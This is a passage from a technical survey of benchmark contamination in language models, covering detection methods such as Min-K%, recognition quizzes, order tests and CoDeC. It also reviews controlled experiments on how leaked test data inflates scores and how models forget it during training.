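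One way to correct for this is to divide the loss by a measure of how well an ordinary compression program, zlib, can shrink the text. Another is Min-K%, from Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*. It uses only the least predictable tokens, because unseen text is more likely to contain a few that the model finds very surprising:

Min-K% score = average of log(probability) over the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities

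For a question of 20 tokens and K = 20, the average covers only the four most surprising tokens. A score closer to zero suggests exposure.

Researchers often measure such methods by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen exposed text gets a score more indicative of exposure than a randomly chosen unexposed one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

Fu and colleagues tested loss-based measures, Min-K%, and measures of memorised tokens and of the model's certainty. They compared examples from the training and test portions of the same datasets so that the exposed and unexposed text would be similar. On pretraining data for Pythia 6.9B and OLMo 2 7B, the average AUC for each dataset was between 49% and 53%, about the same as guessing. One loss-based measure reached 99.4% on a medical dataset used for fine-tuning, so the method can work when a model has trained more intensively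 on a small dataset.

Fu and colleagues suspect that models learn general patterns during pretraining instead of memorising individual examples. The test may also have been unusually hard. *Uncovering the Tells* points out that random splits of the same data share many phrases, so a model may have seen much of an "unexposed" text elsewhere.

The results changed when the exposed and unexposed texts came from different subjects. AUC was high if the exposed texts were on the more predictable subject and low if they were on the less predictable one. A loss-based test can therefore appear to detect exposure when it is detecting a difference in how predictable the subjects are.

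### Completing or recognising exact wording

A researcher who can't see a model's probabilities can give it the start of a benchmark example and ask it to continue. An exact continuation of a long, unusual text is strong evidence of exposure, but models usually need to see a text repeatedly before they can reproduce it, according to research reviewed by Fu and colleagues.

Golchin and Surdeanu test whether a model can recognise a text, which is easier than reproducing it. They give the model five options: the original example, three versions in which GPT-4 has replaced some words with synonyms, and "none of these". Models favour some positions regardless of content, so the researchers first run a quiz without the original. In one such quiz of 100 questions, GPT-4 chose A 29 times, "none of these" 71 times, and never B, C or D. When the original was in position B, GPT-4 chose it 88 times.

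They then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 1,000 examples from each of two datasets released in 2023, and tested the quiz on 100 of those examples. The quiz detected 70 to 87 of them as training data, while asking the models to complete the examples detected at most one.

When only half of the 100 examples had been in the training data, the quiz flagged 47% to 49%. These estimates look more accurate than they are, because missed examples and false alarms partly cancelled out. For GPT-3.5 on AuTexTification, one of the two datasets, the reported precision and recall imply that the quiz flagged 35 of the 50 exposed examples and 13 of the 50 unexposed ones.

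A capable model might also pick the original because the synonyms sound less natural. Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, addressed this by comparing books published before and after a model's training data were collected. They asked OpenAI models to distinguish original paragraphs of O'Reilly technology books from paraphrases by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and presented the options in all 24 possible orders. A model that relied only on recognizing human writing should do equally well on both groups of books.

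For paywalled text, GPT-4o's recognition rates separated the older books from the newer ones with an AUC of 82%, while GPT-4o Mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 56% and 54%. The GPT-4o result is based on only 24 books and has a 95% interval of 60% to 96%. Rosenblat and colleagues treat recognition as evidence, but not proof, that a model was trained on the books. Running the same test on the passages in a question-answering benchmark could help detect whether their source text was in a model's training data.

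### A truncated-question test under simulated leakage

Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, compared several tests by controlling which questions a model was trained on. For each of four models, they chose 600 questions that the model had answered incorrectly and predicted unusually poorly. They trained the model on 300 of them for ten passes, then checked how well each test identified those 300. The F1 scores below combine each test's precision and recall in flagging the trained questions.

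| What counts as a sign of exposure | F1 on MMLU | F1 on HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Answering correctly from only the last seven words of the question and the options | 51–69% | 61–71% |
| Giving the published order of the options the highest probability | 79–85% | 78–96% |
| Reproducing the wording of the options | 82–88% | 96–100% |

The truncated-question test is the most similar to a closed-book test, because it checks whether a model can answer without information it should need. It was a poor detector. For four of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, its F1 was lower than the 67% that flagging every question would give.

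Clues in the options and lucky guesses could cause false alarms, and models that had seen the questions could still fail to answer them. Hidayat and colleagues found that the models often answered leaked questions incorrectly, even when a test could detect that they had memorised the wording. In those cases, a closed-book test would also miss the exposure.

The wording test is less reliable on real benchmarks than the table suggests. It flags a question if the model reproduces even one of the four options, and some MMLU questions use stock options such as "True, False". It flagged 38% of MMLU for Llama 3.1 8B, but the model answered 51% of the flagged questions correctly, compared with 59% of the whole benchmark. Either many flags were false alarms or the model had memorised wording without learning the answers.

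### Testing for the published order

Few of these methods have a known limit on false alarms. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2024) designed one that does in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black-Box Language Models*. The order of examples in a benchmark file is often arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the file should not systematically give that order a higher probability than a shuffled version. A model that memorised parts of the file may do so.

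In its simplest form, the test calculates the probability of the whole dataset in its published order and in many random orders. Then:

p = (1 + number of shuffled orders at least as probable as the published one) / (1 + number of shuffled orders)

If the published order scores higher than all 999 shuffled ones, p is 0.001. A clean model has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing that result, provided the published order is arbitrary.

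According to the 2023 preprint, the test could detect contamination in models with only 1.4 billion parameters, even when the test set had 1,000 examples and appeared just a few times in the pretraining data. The test also found little evidence of pervasive contamination in four widely used public models. It doesn't need the training data or the model's weights, but it does need token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

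A positive result points to item exposure, since learning the facts from an encyclopedia wouldn't teach a model the order of a benchmark's questions. A negative result is much weaker evidence against exposure because, as Golchin and Surdeanu note, the method assumes that the training data contained the examples in the same order as the published file.

The limit on false alarms also fails if the order isn't arbitrary. SQuAD lists questions about the same paragraph together, and any competent model would assign that order a higher probability than one that jumps between subjects. A researcher would have to shuffle the paragraphs while keeping each one's questions together, or test only one question per paragraph.

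This could affect the results of *MEGAVERSE* (2023), a multilingual evaluation that applied the order test to open models with about 7 billion parameters. It reported contamination in every model except the base version of Gemma, using a threshold of p < 0.001. One of the flagged datasets was XQuAD, a translation of part of SQuAD with several questions about each paragraph. If the shuffling separated those questions, the test could have flagged a model that was never trained on XQuAD.

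Benchmark makers can get a similar guarantee by planting markers before they publish. *DyePack* describes using examples with randomly chosen target answers as markers, so that a model could reliably give those answers only if it had trained on them. If there were five markers, each with ten possible answers, a model that hadn't trained on them would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching all five. The method doesn't need token probabilities, but it doesn't work for benchmarks that are already public.

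### CoDeC: context from the same dataset

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) presents CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context), a method developed at NVIDIA that also compares a model with and without context. The context is another example from the same dataset, not the passage that contains the answer. CoDeC measures how well the model predicts the text of an example instead of whether it can answer a question.

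The idea is that an example from an unfamiliar dataset helps the model predict similar text. If the model was trained on the dataset, the example adds little and may disrupt what the model has memorised. For instance, Pythia 1.4B was not trained on GSM8K, and it predicted a maths problem from that dataset about a school class better after one about tickets to a ball game. But it was trained on physics abstracts from arXiv, and it predicted one about trapping cold atoms worse after another about a trapped ion.

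CoDeC has four steps:

1. Calculate the average log-probability of the tokens in example x by itself.
2. Put one or more randomly chosen examples from the same dataset before x, and calculate the average for x again. The main experiments use one.
3. Subtract the first average from the second to get Δ(x). A negative value means that the context made x harder to predict.
4. Repeat for every example and calculate the share of negative values.

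The score for a dataset of N examples is:

S = (1/N) Σ 1[Δ(xᵢ) < 0]

The term 1[...] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Here is a calculation for five examples with invented numbers:

| Example | Log-probability alone | With context | Δ | Counts towards S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.10 | −1.90 | +0.20 | 0 |
| B | −1.40 | −1.55 | −0.15 | 1 |
| C | −2.60 | −2.20 | +0.40 | 0 |
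| D | −1.80 | −1.82 | −0.02 | 1 |
| E | −2.30 | −2.05 | +0.25 | 0 |

Context made two of the five examples harder to predict, so S = 2/5 = 40%. Only the sign of each change matters, so the tiny drop for D counts as much as the larger one for B.

Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on 13 models with public training data, comparing datasets known to be in each model's training data with datasets published later. CoDeC separated the two groups with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 75.7% for loss, 78.5% for Min-K% and 89.6% for the zlib method. These figures measure how well the methods classify whole datasets, which is easier than classifying individual examples because small signals add up across examples.

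The exposed datasets in this test were mostly large collections, such as Wikipedia and GitHub, and the unexposed ones included many benchmarks. The 99.9% therefore doesn't directly measure how well CoDeC finds a small benchmark in a huge training set. Other experiments partly test this. When Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned models on particular datasets, the scores for those datasets rose above 90%. They also detected a benchmark that they had mixed with other training text.

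### What a high CoDeC score means

Zawalski and colleagues treat a score above 80% as a warning of contamination. Nearly all the unexposed datasets scored below 60%, and most scored below 20%. Scores near 60% came from datasets that resembled the training data, such as news and product reviews, or had examples so varied that one gave little help with another. Zawalski and colleagues therefore recommend running several models on the same dataset, including one that can't have seen it, and looking for outliers.

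They state that high scores "do not prove that a dataset was in the training corpus", because similar text can also raise the scores. When they fine-tuned Pythia on some MMLU questions, the score was also high for MMLU questions the model had not been trained on.

A result from Qwen 2.5 suggests that this doesn't always happen. Its developers deliberately trained it on GSM8K's training questions but removed those that overlapped heavily with the test questions. It scored 100% on the training questions and 27% on the test questions, although the two sets are very similar. The MMLU result may reflect how intensively fine-tuning exposes a model to one kind of text.

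Zawalski and colleagues also applied CoDeC to more than 40 recent models, and most scored below 80% on the benchmarks. A few came close to that level, including Phi-4-reasoning-plus on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. That set has only 30 problems, so a score of 75% would have a 95% interval of about 15 points either way.

CoDeC's scores can also be too high or too low. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, scored above 99% on every dataset, apparently because it tended to end the text and start a chat. A dataset made of copies of one text scores zero whether or not the model was trained on it, because the context already contains the text. The largest models usually scored low, which Zawalski and colleagues attribute to better generalisation. It is hard to know whether those models had less exposure to the benchmarks or whether CoDeC is less sensitive to it.

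### A version without token probabilities

*Uncovering the Tells*, from November 2026, adapts this idea to models that return only text. The researchers give a model the start of a document and check whether it predicts the next token correctly, then repeat the test with extracts from three similar documents placed before it. They count how many predictions change from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The score is the share of these changes that went from right to wrong.

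Context changes the prediction at only about 10% of positions, so testing every position would waste most of the queries. The method chooses up to 16 positions in each document where the preceding words also occur in the context. Each position takes two queries, one with context and one without, so testing 100 documents per dataset takes at most 100 × 16 × 2 = 3,200 queries.

On 11 open models, the method separated exposed from unexposed datasets with an average AUC of 0.952. With a threshold set for each model using only the other models' results, it detected 116 of 129 exposed datasets and wrongly flagged 9 of 179 unexposed ones. Six of the nine false alarms came from the same set of recent patents.

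It worked much worse on commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually replied as an assistant instead of continuing the document, and produced the expected token at only about 1% of positions. Opus received the maximum score of 1.00 on one set of maths problems because of three changed predictions in a single document. The researchers call the Claude results unreliable.

The results for Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models were also unclear, because text they had probably trained on scored close to new text from 2026. The researchers suggest that as models improve, they predict common text so well that context rarely changes their predictions. They describe these tests as exploratory and say evidence from a model's outputs alone can't prove that its developers used particular data.

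### Separating exposure from topic and date

Most tests of these detectors compare older text that a model trained on with newer text that it didn't, so a method could succeed just by detecting differences in date, topic or format. *Uncovering the Tells* measured this problem in its own data by training a simple classifier on the words and characters in the documents. The classifier used no language model, yet it separated exposed from unexposed datasets with an AUC of 71.8%.

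They then removed the link between exposure and type of text by fine-tuning 56 models, randomly choosing which of 16 datasets to include for each. The table compares the results with those for ordinary pretraining data.

| Method | AUC, pretraining data | AUC, randomly assigned fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 58.5% | 84.9% |
| Min-K% | 59.9% | 87.9% |
| zlib | 75.9% | 55.0% |
| CoDeC | 96.1% | 95.1% |
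| Black-box method | 95.2% | 85.8% |
| Accuracy without context | 79.1% | 92.3% |

The zlib method's performance fell almost to chance, so part of its earlier success probably came from differences between the datasets. CoDeC did well in both settings, which is better evidence for it than the original 99.9% result, especially since a different group ran the test.

"Accuracy without context" is the share of next tokens that the model predicted correctly at the positions chosen by the black-box method. It is the measure in the table most similar to a closed-book score. It detected contamination better than the black-box method for the fine-tuned models but much worse for the pretraining data. Fine-tuning experiments, such as Lewis and colleagues' study of repeated questions, may therefore make the closed-book score look better at detecting pretraining exposure than it is. The comparison with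 closed-book scores is only approximate, because none of the measures in the table involved answering questions.

Training that takes place after a model has seen a benchmark can also weaken the signals that these tests look for.

### Where the closed-book comparison fits

A high closed-book score can have causes other than item exposure. The order test and planted markers give more specific evidence of exposure, but they work only under stricter conditions. CoDeC has the best measured performance when token probabilities are available, but it can't distinguish the benchmark from very similar text. When the training data are public, a direct search is more informative than any of these tests.

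A researcher who can only ask a model questions can combine the closed-book comparison with a recognition quiz and with new questions, as in *ConStat*. These methods have different weaknesses, so agreement between them is more convincing than a high score on one.

| Method | Access needed | Exposure it can detect | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the training data | Training data | Item, source or fact exposure, depending on the search | No general error rate; simple searches miss rewording |
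| Loss, Min-K% and zlib | Token probabilities | Familiar text, from the benchmark or its sources | Loss and Min-K% were close to guessing on similar pretraining text; zlib did little better than guessing under random exposure |
| Completing the wording | Text output | Heavily memorised text | Found at most 1 of 100 exposed examples |
| Recognising the wording | Text output | Familiar text, from the benchmark or its sources | Found 70–87 of 100 exposed examples; false alarms reached 26% in one mixed set |
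| Order test | Token probabilities | Item exposure, with examples in the published order | The researcher sets the false-alarm rate, if the order is arbitrary |
| CoDeC | Token probabilities | The dataset or very similar text | AUC of 95–99.9% |
| Black-box version of CoDeC | Next-token predictions | The dataset or very similar text | AUC of 86–95% on open models; unreliable on Claude |
| Closed-book and context-supplied scores | Text output, reference answers and gold passages | Fact, source or item exposure, without distinguishing them | In *NanoKnow*, 19.6% correct when the search found the fact and 0.8% when it didn't; no established error rate for item exposure |

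## How far does contamination distort benchmark results?

A benchmark can be in a model's training data without changing the model's score. The distortion is the difference between the model's actual score and the score it would have got if it had never seen the test. Researchers measure this difference by training similar models with and without the test material. In their experiments, the results range from no measurable change to nearly perfect scores.

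### A test with unguessable answers

In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) built tasks whose answers a model could neither know in advance nor work out. Each task describes a database query or a small Python function with one value missing. The model sees an arbitrary key and four candidate values, and has to choose the value that a private list assigns to that key. A program inserts the chosen value and runs the result on hidden test data. Singh kept a task only if exactly one of the four values gave the right output on all the test data.

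The experiment used 2,048 task families, each with one private answer and three versions of the task. Singh split the families into two balanced halves and trained pairs of adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a finished model. In each pair, one adapter learned the private answers for one half and the other learned the rest. Every family therefore had one score from an adapter trained on its answer and one from an adapter that wasn't, so easier tasks in one half couldn't bias the comparison.

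| Model and task type | Answer not seen | Answer seen | Gain (points) | Gain when reworded | Gain with renamed data fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database queries | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, database queries | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

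Without the answers, the models scored about 25%, as expected from guessing among four options. Every gain in the table has a 95% interval above zero, so exposure raised the scores.

The gains are small considering how intensively the adapters were trained. Each private answer appeared in two formats, and Singh repeated each 32 times. The models recalled only about 4% to 14% of the answers, after correction for lucky guesses.

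The sizes of these gains don't carry over directly to benchmarks that leak into pretraining data. Singh trained the adapters after pretraining, on a small dataset, and tested them with multiple-choice questions. The adapter scales were between 0.28 and 0.44, so the learned changes presumably applied at less than half strength. Different scales could have produced larger or smaller gains. Singh also used only one adapter for each half of the tasks, so the intervals don't cover variation between training runs.

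The gains likely survived rewording because all three versions of a task contain the same key, so a model that remembers which value goes with the key can ignore the rest of the text. The same could happen with a benchmark question about a named person if the name alone is enough for the model to recall the answer.

### How many copies it takes

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) added copies of the MATH test, a set of 5,000 competition problems with written solutions, to pretraining data. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters. For each size, they trained separate models on data with different numbers of copies, from none to as many as 3,162.

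With 10 or fewer copies of the test in their training data, the models scored about as low as models that had never seen it. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to near the maximum. One hundred copies of MATH come to about 140 million tokens, or roughly 2% of the largest model's training data. A single benchmark would make up a far smaller share of an ordinary web crawl.

A single copy affected the loss rather than the score. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to estimate the lowest loss on MATH that a model could reach with unlimited training on clean data. Almost all the models trained on even one copy had a loss below that estimate. A test based on loss could therefore find strong signs of exposure in a model whose benchmark score had barely changed.

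In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) found that far fewer copies were enough to raise scores on other benchmarks. They planted questions from seven benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, in the training data and compared accuracy on these with accuracy on held-out questions. Like Schaeffer and colleagues, they trained the models on about 20 tokens per parameter.

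| Parameters | Held-out questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four copies added about 6 points to the smallest model's score and almost 16 to the largest model's. Answer length probably explains much of the difference from MATH. On a multiple-choice test, the model only has to give the right option a slightly higher probability than the others, whereas on MATH it has to write a solution of up to about 2,000 tokens, and one wrong token can lead it away from the memorised text.

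The chance of reproducing a solution of T tokens is the product of the chances of getting each token right:

P(T) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

If a model has a 99% chance of getting each token right, it reproduces a 100-token solution about 37% of the time and a 400-token solution about 2% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues found that scores generally fell as solutions got longer. But length made almost no difference for models that had seen a great many copies of the solutions and always chose the most likely token, because their predictions became more certain as the solution went on.

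Their scores, however, depended heavily on temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely token. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut the scores of models trained on 1,000 copies of the test by a factor of up to 40, to the level of models that had never seen the test. At low contamination, the same change only halved the scores.

Closed-book questions usually have answers of a few words, so it should take far fewer copies in the training data to raise scores on them than on MATH. This fits the result from Wei and colleagues, whose models did better on PopQA's short factual questions after training on a single copy.

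Schaeffer and colleagues also found that a bug made a widely used scoring program mark about 30% of MATH's own reference solutions as wrong. An error that large could easily distort a comparison more than a few copies of the test in the pretraining data would.

### Questions without their answers

The experiments so far planted questions together with their answers. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when only one of the two leaks. They studied translation, where the question is a sentence in one language and the answer is its translation. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens, and measured quality with BLEU, which scores how closely a translation's wording matches a reference from 0 to 100.

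Before planting anything, they searched their training data for the test sentences and removed from the test the roughly 10% that were already there. They then trained a clean model and started each contaminated run from one of its checkpoints (copies saved partway through training).

When the training data contained both the test sentences and their translations, scores rose by as much as 9 BLEU points for the smaller model and 30 for the larger one. On average, the larger model's gain was 2.5 times as big. Including only the original sentences or only the translations had smaller and less consistent effects.

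Real translation pairs are good training material, so the models might have become better translators. To check this, Kocyigit and colleagues also tested them on the following year's sentences, which weren't in the training data. Improvements on the leaked test were up to 26 points larger than on the new one, so most of that gain came from training on the test.

Even when sentences and their translations appeared as separate documents, scores rose more than when only the translations were present. A leaked answer file could therefore raise scores even if the questions are elsewhere in the data. The largest gains came from sentence-translation pairs in the same format as the test.

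Contamination had almost no effect on scores for Acehnese, Wolof and Yoruba, which the researchers had left out of the rest of the training data. Even with 100 copies of the test in its training data, the 8-billion-parameter model scored below 2 BLEU on all three. A model apparently needs some knowledge of a language before a leaked test in that language can raise its score. A low score on a test in a rare language is therefore weak evidence that the test was not in the training data.

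### An earlier experiment on SQuAD

In 2024, Palavalli and colleagues continued the pretraining of GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model, on different altered versions of the test examples from SQuAD, a reading test. They then fine-tuned each resulting model on ordinary SQuAD training questions and tested it with the passages supplied.

They also prepared equally large sets of clean SQuAD examples and altered them in the same ways. These sets show how much of any gain came from practising the task rather than seeing the test. A model given only the fine-tuning scored 41.8% by exact match.

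| Added to pretraining | Test examples | Clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 53–54% | 52.4% |
| Copies with answers written by GPT-3.5 | 52.7% | 50.6% |
| Copies turned into multiple-choice questions | 48.1% | 51.3% |
| Questions and answers without the passages | 38.8% | 44.6% |

Training on exact copies of the test raised the score by about 12 points over fine-tuning alone, while training on clean examples raised it by almost 11. The exact copies therefore added only about one point more than clean examples, which is roughly the experiment's margin of error. Comparing a contaminated model with one that had not been trained on the task would have greatly exaggerated the effect of contamination.

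Models that saw copies with machine-written answers did almost as well as models that saw exact copies, although a search for exact matches could miss the rewritten answers. Changing the format lowered scores more. Models that saw the test as multiple-choice questions did worse than models that saw clean multiple-choice questions. Models that saw only questions and answers did worse than models with no extra pretraining, perhaps because they had been trained to answer without reading.

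These results might be specific to SQuAD, where a model can find the answer in the passage without remembering anything. On the Children's Book Test, exact copies of the test gave a score of 52.1%, about 8 points higher than the 44.2% for clean examples. Palavalli and colleagues used a single small model and planted the test near the end of its training. They didn't measure closed-book scores, which the same leak might have raised much more.

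### Forgetting during long training

Further training can erase the effect of a leaked test. Bordt and colleagues planted questions early in the training of a 124-million-parameter model and then continued with fresh text. After the model had trained on seven times the standard 20 tokens per parameter, it did no better on the planted questions, even those that had appeared 144 times, than on the held-out ones. Developers now train most models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

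The advantage from contamination disappeared only when the model was trained on new text. When the researchers instead repeated the same 100 million tokens, the model stopped forgetting before the advantage was gone.

They found something similar in a larger model, OLMo 7B. They added four copies of each of four benchmarks to the training data of a partly trained version, and its accuracy rose by 17 points on average. After another 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. On WinoGrande and ARC-Easy, the model was no longer significantly better than before the leak. On HellaSwag and PIQA, a benchmark of practical common sense, it kept an advantage of about 2 points.

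Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at each training step. The share of an update from step t₁ that directly remains at step t₂ is:

w = (1 − γλ) multiplied by itself once for every step from t₁ + 1 to t₂

Here γ is the learning rate, which usually changes during training, and λ is the strength of the decay. If γ were constant at 0.0003 and λ were 0.1, each step would remove 0.003% of the update, and half the update would be gone after about 23,000 steps. In the experiments, models forgot the planted questions faster than this formula predicts.

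Bordt and colleagues used the formula to estimate what much larger models retain, since they couldn't repeat training runs of that size. They concluded that OLMo 7B has probably forgotten the data from the first 40% of its training, and Llama 3 405B the data from the first 10%. An early update can still affect the direction of later training after its direct contribution has disappeared.

Forgetting reduces the distortion less if copies of a benchmark keep appearing during training. Bordt and colleagues found the largest advantage for questions spread evenly through training, and Kocyigit and colleagues found the same for translation. In the translation study, adding a test at one point early in training made scores jump and then fall back. For German to English with 100 copies, a spike of about 70 BLEU points shrank to about 40 after 100,000 more steps. Evenly spread copies produced no spike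 but led to the highest final score. Developers normally shuffle pretraining data, so even spacing is the more realistic case.

Many developers also save curated material, including question-and-answer data, for the end of training, as the *Olmo 3* developers did. If a benchmark gets into that data, the model has little training left in which to forget it.

### What developers have reported

Some developers have estimated the effect for their own models by comparing scores on the full test with scores on the questions that a search didn't find in the training data. Bordt and colleagues quote OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which concluded that "contamination overall has very little effect on the reported results". They also cite Meta's report on Llama 3, which estimated gains of up to 8 points on PIQA and 14 on HellaSwag.

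Comparing scores on the full test and its clean part can make a real effect look small. Suppose a quarter of the questions leaked and the model scores 12 points higher on them than it otherwise would. The full test score is then only 3 points higher than the clean score, because the other three quarters of the questions didn't leak. Three points is a fair estimate of how much the overall score rose, but someone could easily mistake it for the effect on a leaked question.

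The leaked and clean questions may also differ in difficulty. If the leaked questions are harder, the comparison could hide the benefit of having seen them, and if they are easier, it could suggest a benefit that doesn't exist. A search that misses reworded copies would count some leaked questions as clean, which would shrink the difference in scores. Developers' reports of little effect are therefore useful, but they are weaker evidence than experiments that choose at random which questions to leak.

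In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks it had helped create, partly because of contamination. It said leading models could reproduce some of the original bug fixes, and many of the tasks its models still failed had faulty tests. Memorised fixes raise scores and faulty tests lower them, so readers can't tell the size of either effect from the published scores alone.

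### Why the results differ

Most of the disagreement comes from a few differences between the experiments. Larger models remember more from the same number of copies, and more training data weakens the effect of each copy. Because developers usually train larger models on more data, these effects work against each other. Bordt and colleagues found that OLMo 7B needed about six times as many tokens as OLMo 1B to forget the same material, which is also the ratio of their sizes. Contamination therefore distorts scores most for large models trained on relatively little data.

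The timing of contamination explains some of the rest, but studies disagree about its effect. Wei and colleagues found that text planted only in the last quarter of training left stronger memories than text spread throughout, while Bordt and colleagues and Kocyigit and colleagues found the opposite. These results may differ because the studies define "late" differently. In Wei and colleagues' runs, planted text could appear until the end of training, but Kocyigit and colleagues added theirs after 90% of training and then continued with other data.

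The effect of rewording is harder to reconcile. Singh's gains persisted when the tasks changed, but when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the MATH problems or changed the numbers, their contaminated models scored almost zero, even after training on hundreds of copies. A short answer attached to a distinctive key is probably much easier to recall from a new question than a long solution is. Schaeffer and colleagues' models were also tiny and might not have been able to handle the new wording.

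In Wei and colleagues' study, the type of material seemed to matter. Their models couldn't answer MMLU questions after training on paraphrases of them, but after training on differently worded versions of invented biographies, they could answer new questions about those people. With high numbers of copies, and when the question gave only the person's name, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on varied versions did better than the one trained on identical copies. A benchmark that leaks in many different wordings might therefore distort results more than one that leaks as a single repeated file, at least when its questions ask for simple facts.

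Contamination can also lower a score. Wei and colleagues planted some WinoGrande questions in the training data in multiple-choice form, then tested models on the same questions as fill-in-the-blank sentences. Accuracy fell as the number of planted copies rose. The models also did worse on near-copies of planted sentences, in which a changed word reversed the answer, than on entirely new sentences, presumably because they gave the memorised answer.

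Nobody has settled how much contamination distorts the leading models' scores. The largest models in the controlled pretraining experiments had 8 billion parameters and trained on at most 500 billion tokens. Larger models might memorise a test from a single copy, or their larger training sets might eliminate the effect. Meta's estimates for Llama 3 suggest that training on trillions of tokens doesn't always eliminate it, but those estimates depend on how well Meta identified the leaked questions.

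Even a large gain from contamination doesn't necessarily change which model ranks first. If every developer trains on the same web pages, a leak might raise all the scores by similar amounts. Xiao and Cheng conclude in their paper's title that contamination "rarely reorders" leaderboards. The ranking is more likely to change when one model has seen much more of a test than its competitors or is better at memorising.

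### Reading tests that also measure knowledge

A model's knowledge can distort a test of reading or retrieval even if the test never leaked. Suppose a model can answer half of the questions from memory, whatever a search system gives it. Two search systems lead it to the right answer on 80% and 60% of the other half. Their overall scores are 90% and 80%, so a real difference of 20 points looks like 10. If K is the share of questions that the model answers from memory:

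observed difference = (1 − K) × difference on the remaining questions

SeedRG's results with retrieval systems on HotpotQA may be an example.

What models already know can also change which one looks best. *ListQA* has 9,045 questions, each answered by a list of facts from a Wikipedia table, such as the songs by one artist nominated for a particular award. It tests nine models both closed-book and with the source page. The table gives F1 scores for seven of them, based on a model grader's judgments of each list item.

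| Model | Closed-book | With the source page | Context gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.6 | 84.7 | 50.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.0 | 83.0 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.0 | 75.8 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 20.4 | 70.6 | 50.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16.0 | 80.5 | 64.5 |
| Magistral Small 24B | 15.8 | 63.5 | 47.7 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 3.3 | 37.6 | 34.3 |

Gemma 4 31B scored 11 points lower than GPT-5.4 mini closed-book. With the source page, it scored almost 5 points higher, and it also overtook Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The closed-book ranking would have been a bad basis for choosing a model to answer questions about company documents.

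The gains from context don't correspond to exposure here. Ministral 3 3B had the lowest closed-book score and also gained the least, because it often failed to build the list even with the facts in its context. Most of these models had probably trained on Wikipedia, the source of every question, so their low closed-book scores more likely reflect the difficulty of recalling a complete list than a lack of exposure.

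*ListQA* reports that all the models did better on timeless questions than on questions limited to particular years, and suggests that training data repeats timeless facts more often. A benchmark with many timeless questions would favour models with broad knowledge, even if the researchers meant to test reading.

### Removing the questions a model already knows

Some researchers respond by removing questions that a model can answer without context. Li and colleagues did this with GPT-4o before comparing prompts that contain a whole long document with prompts that contain only the parts a search system selects. Their filter kept 13,628 of 19,188 questions from 12 datasets, or 71%. The share kept ranged from about a third of Natural Questions to all of MultiDoc2Dial, which is based on dialogues.

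On the remaining questions, supplying the whole text led to the right answer 56.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the search system. There were 2,287 questions that only the whole-text method got right and 1,294 that only the search system did. Without the filter, both methods would have got credit for many questions that GPT-4o could answer without either, and the difference between them would probably have looked smaller.

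Filtering also changes the mix of questions in the test. Four of the datasets come from Wikipedia, and their share of the questions fell from 41% to 31%. The whole-text method led by 12.5 points on those four datasets but by only 5 on the others. If the Wikipedia datasets kept their original weight, the overall lead would be about 8 points instead of 7.3. That difference is small, but a similar one could change the ranking of two methods with closer scores.

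Within each dataset, the filter removes well-known facts and keeps obscure ones. It also keeps questions with wrong reference answers, because a model's correct answer won't match them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong references and the model can answer half of the others from memory. The filter leaves 475 questions with correct references and all 50 with wrong ones, so the share with wrong references rises from 5% to 9.5%. A researcher could reduce this problem by checking a sample of the remaining questions by hand.

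Li and colleagues weakened their filter by scoring with exact match, which kept questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly without the passage but in different words. With the passage, the model might have copied the reference wording and been marked correct. Some of the apparent benefit of the documents could come from such cases.

Using the filtered questions to compare models creates a more serious bias. The filter removes questions that GPT-4o could answer from memory but keeps those that only another model could. With Li and colleagues' best search method, GPT-4 Turbo answered 37.7% of a smaller filtered set correctly, compared with 38.5% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's lead might have been larger on questions that neither model could answer closed-book.

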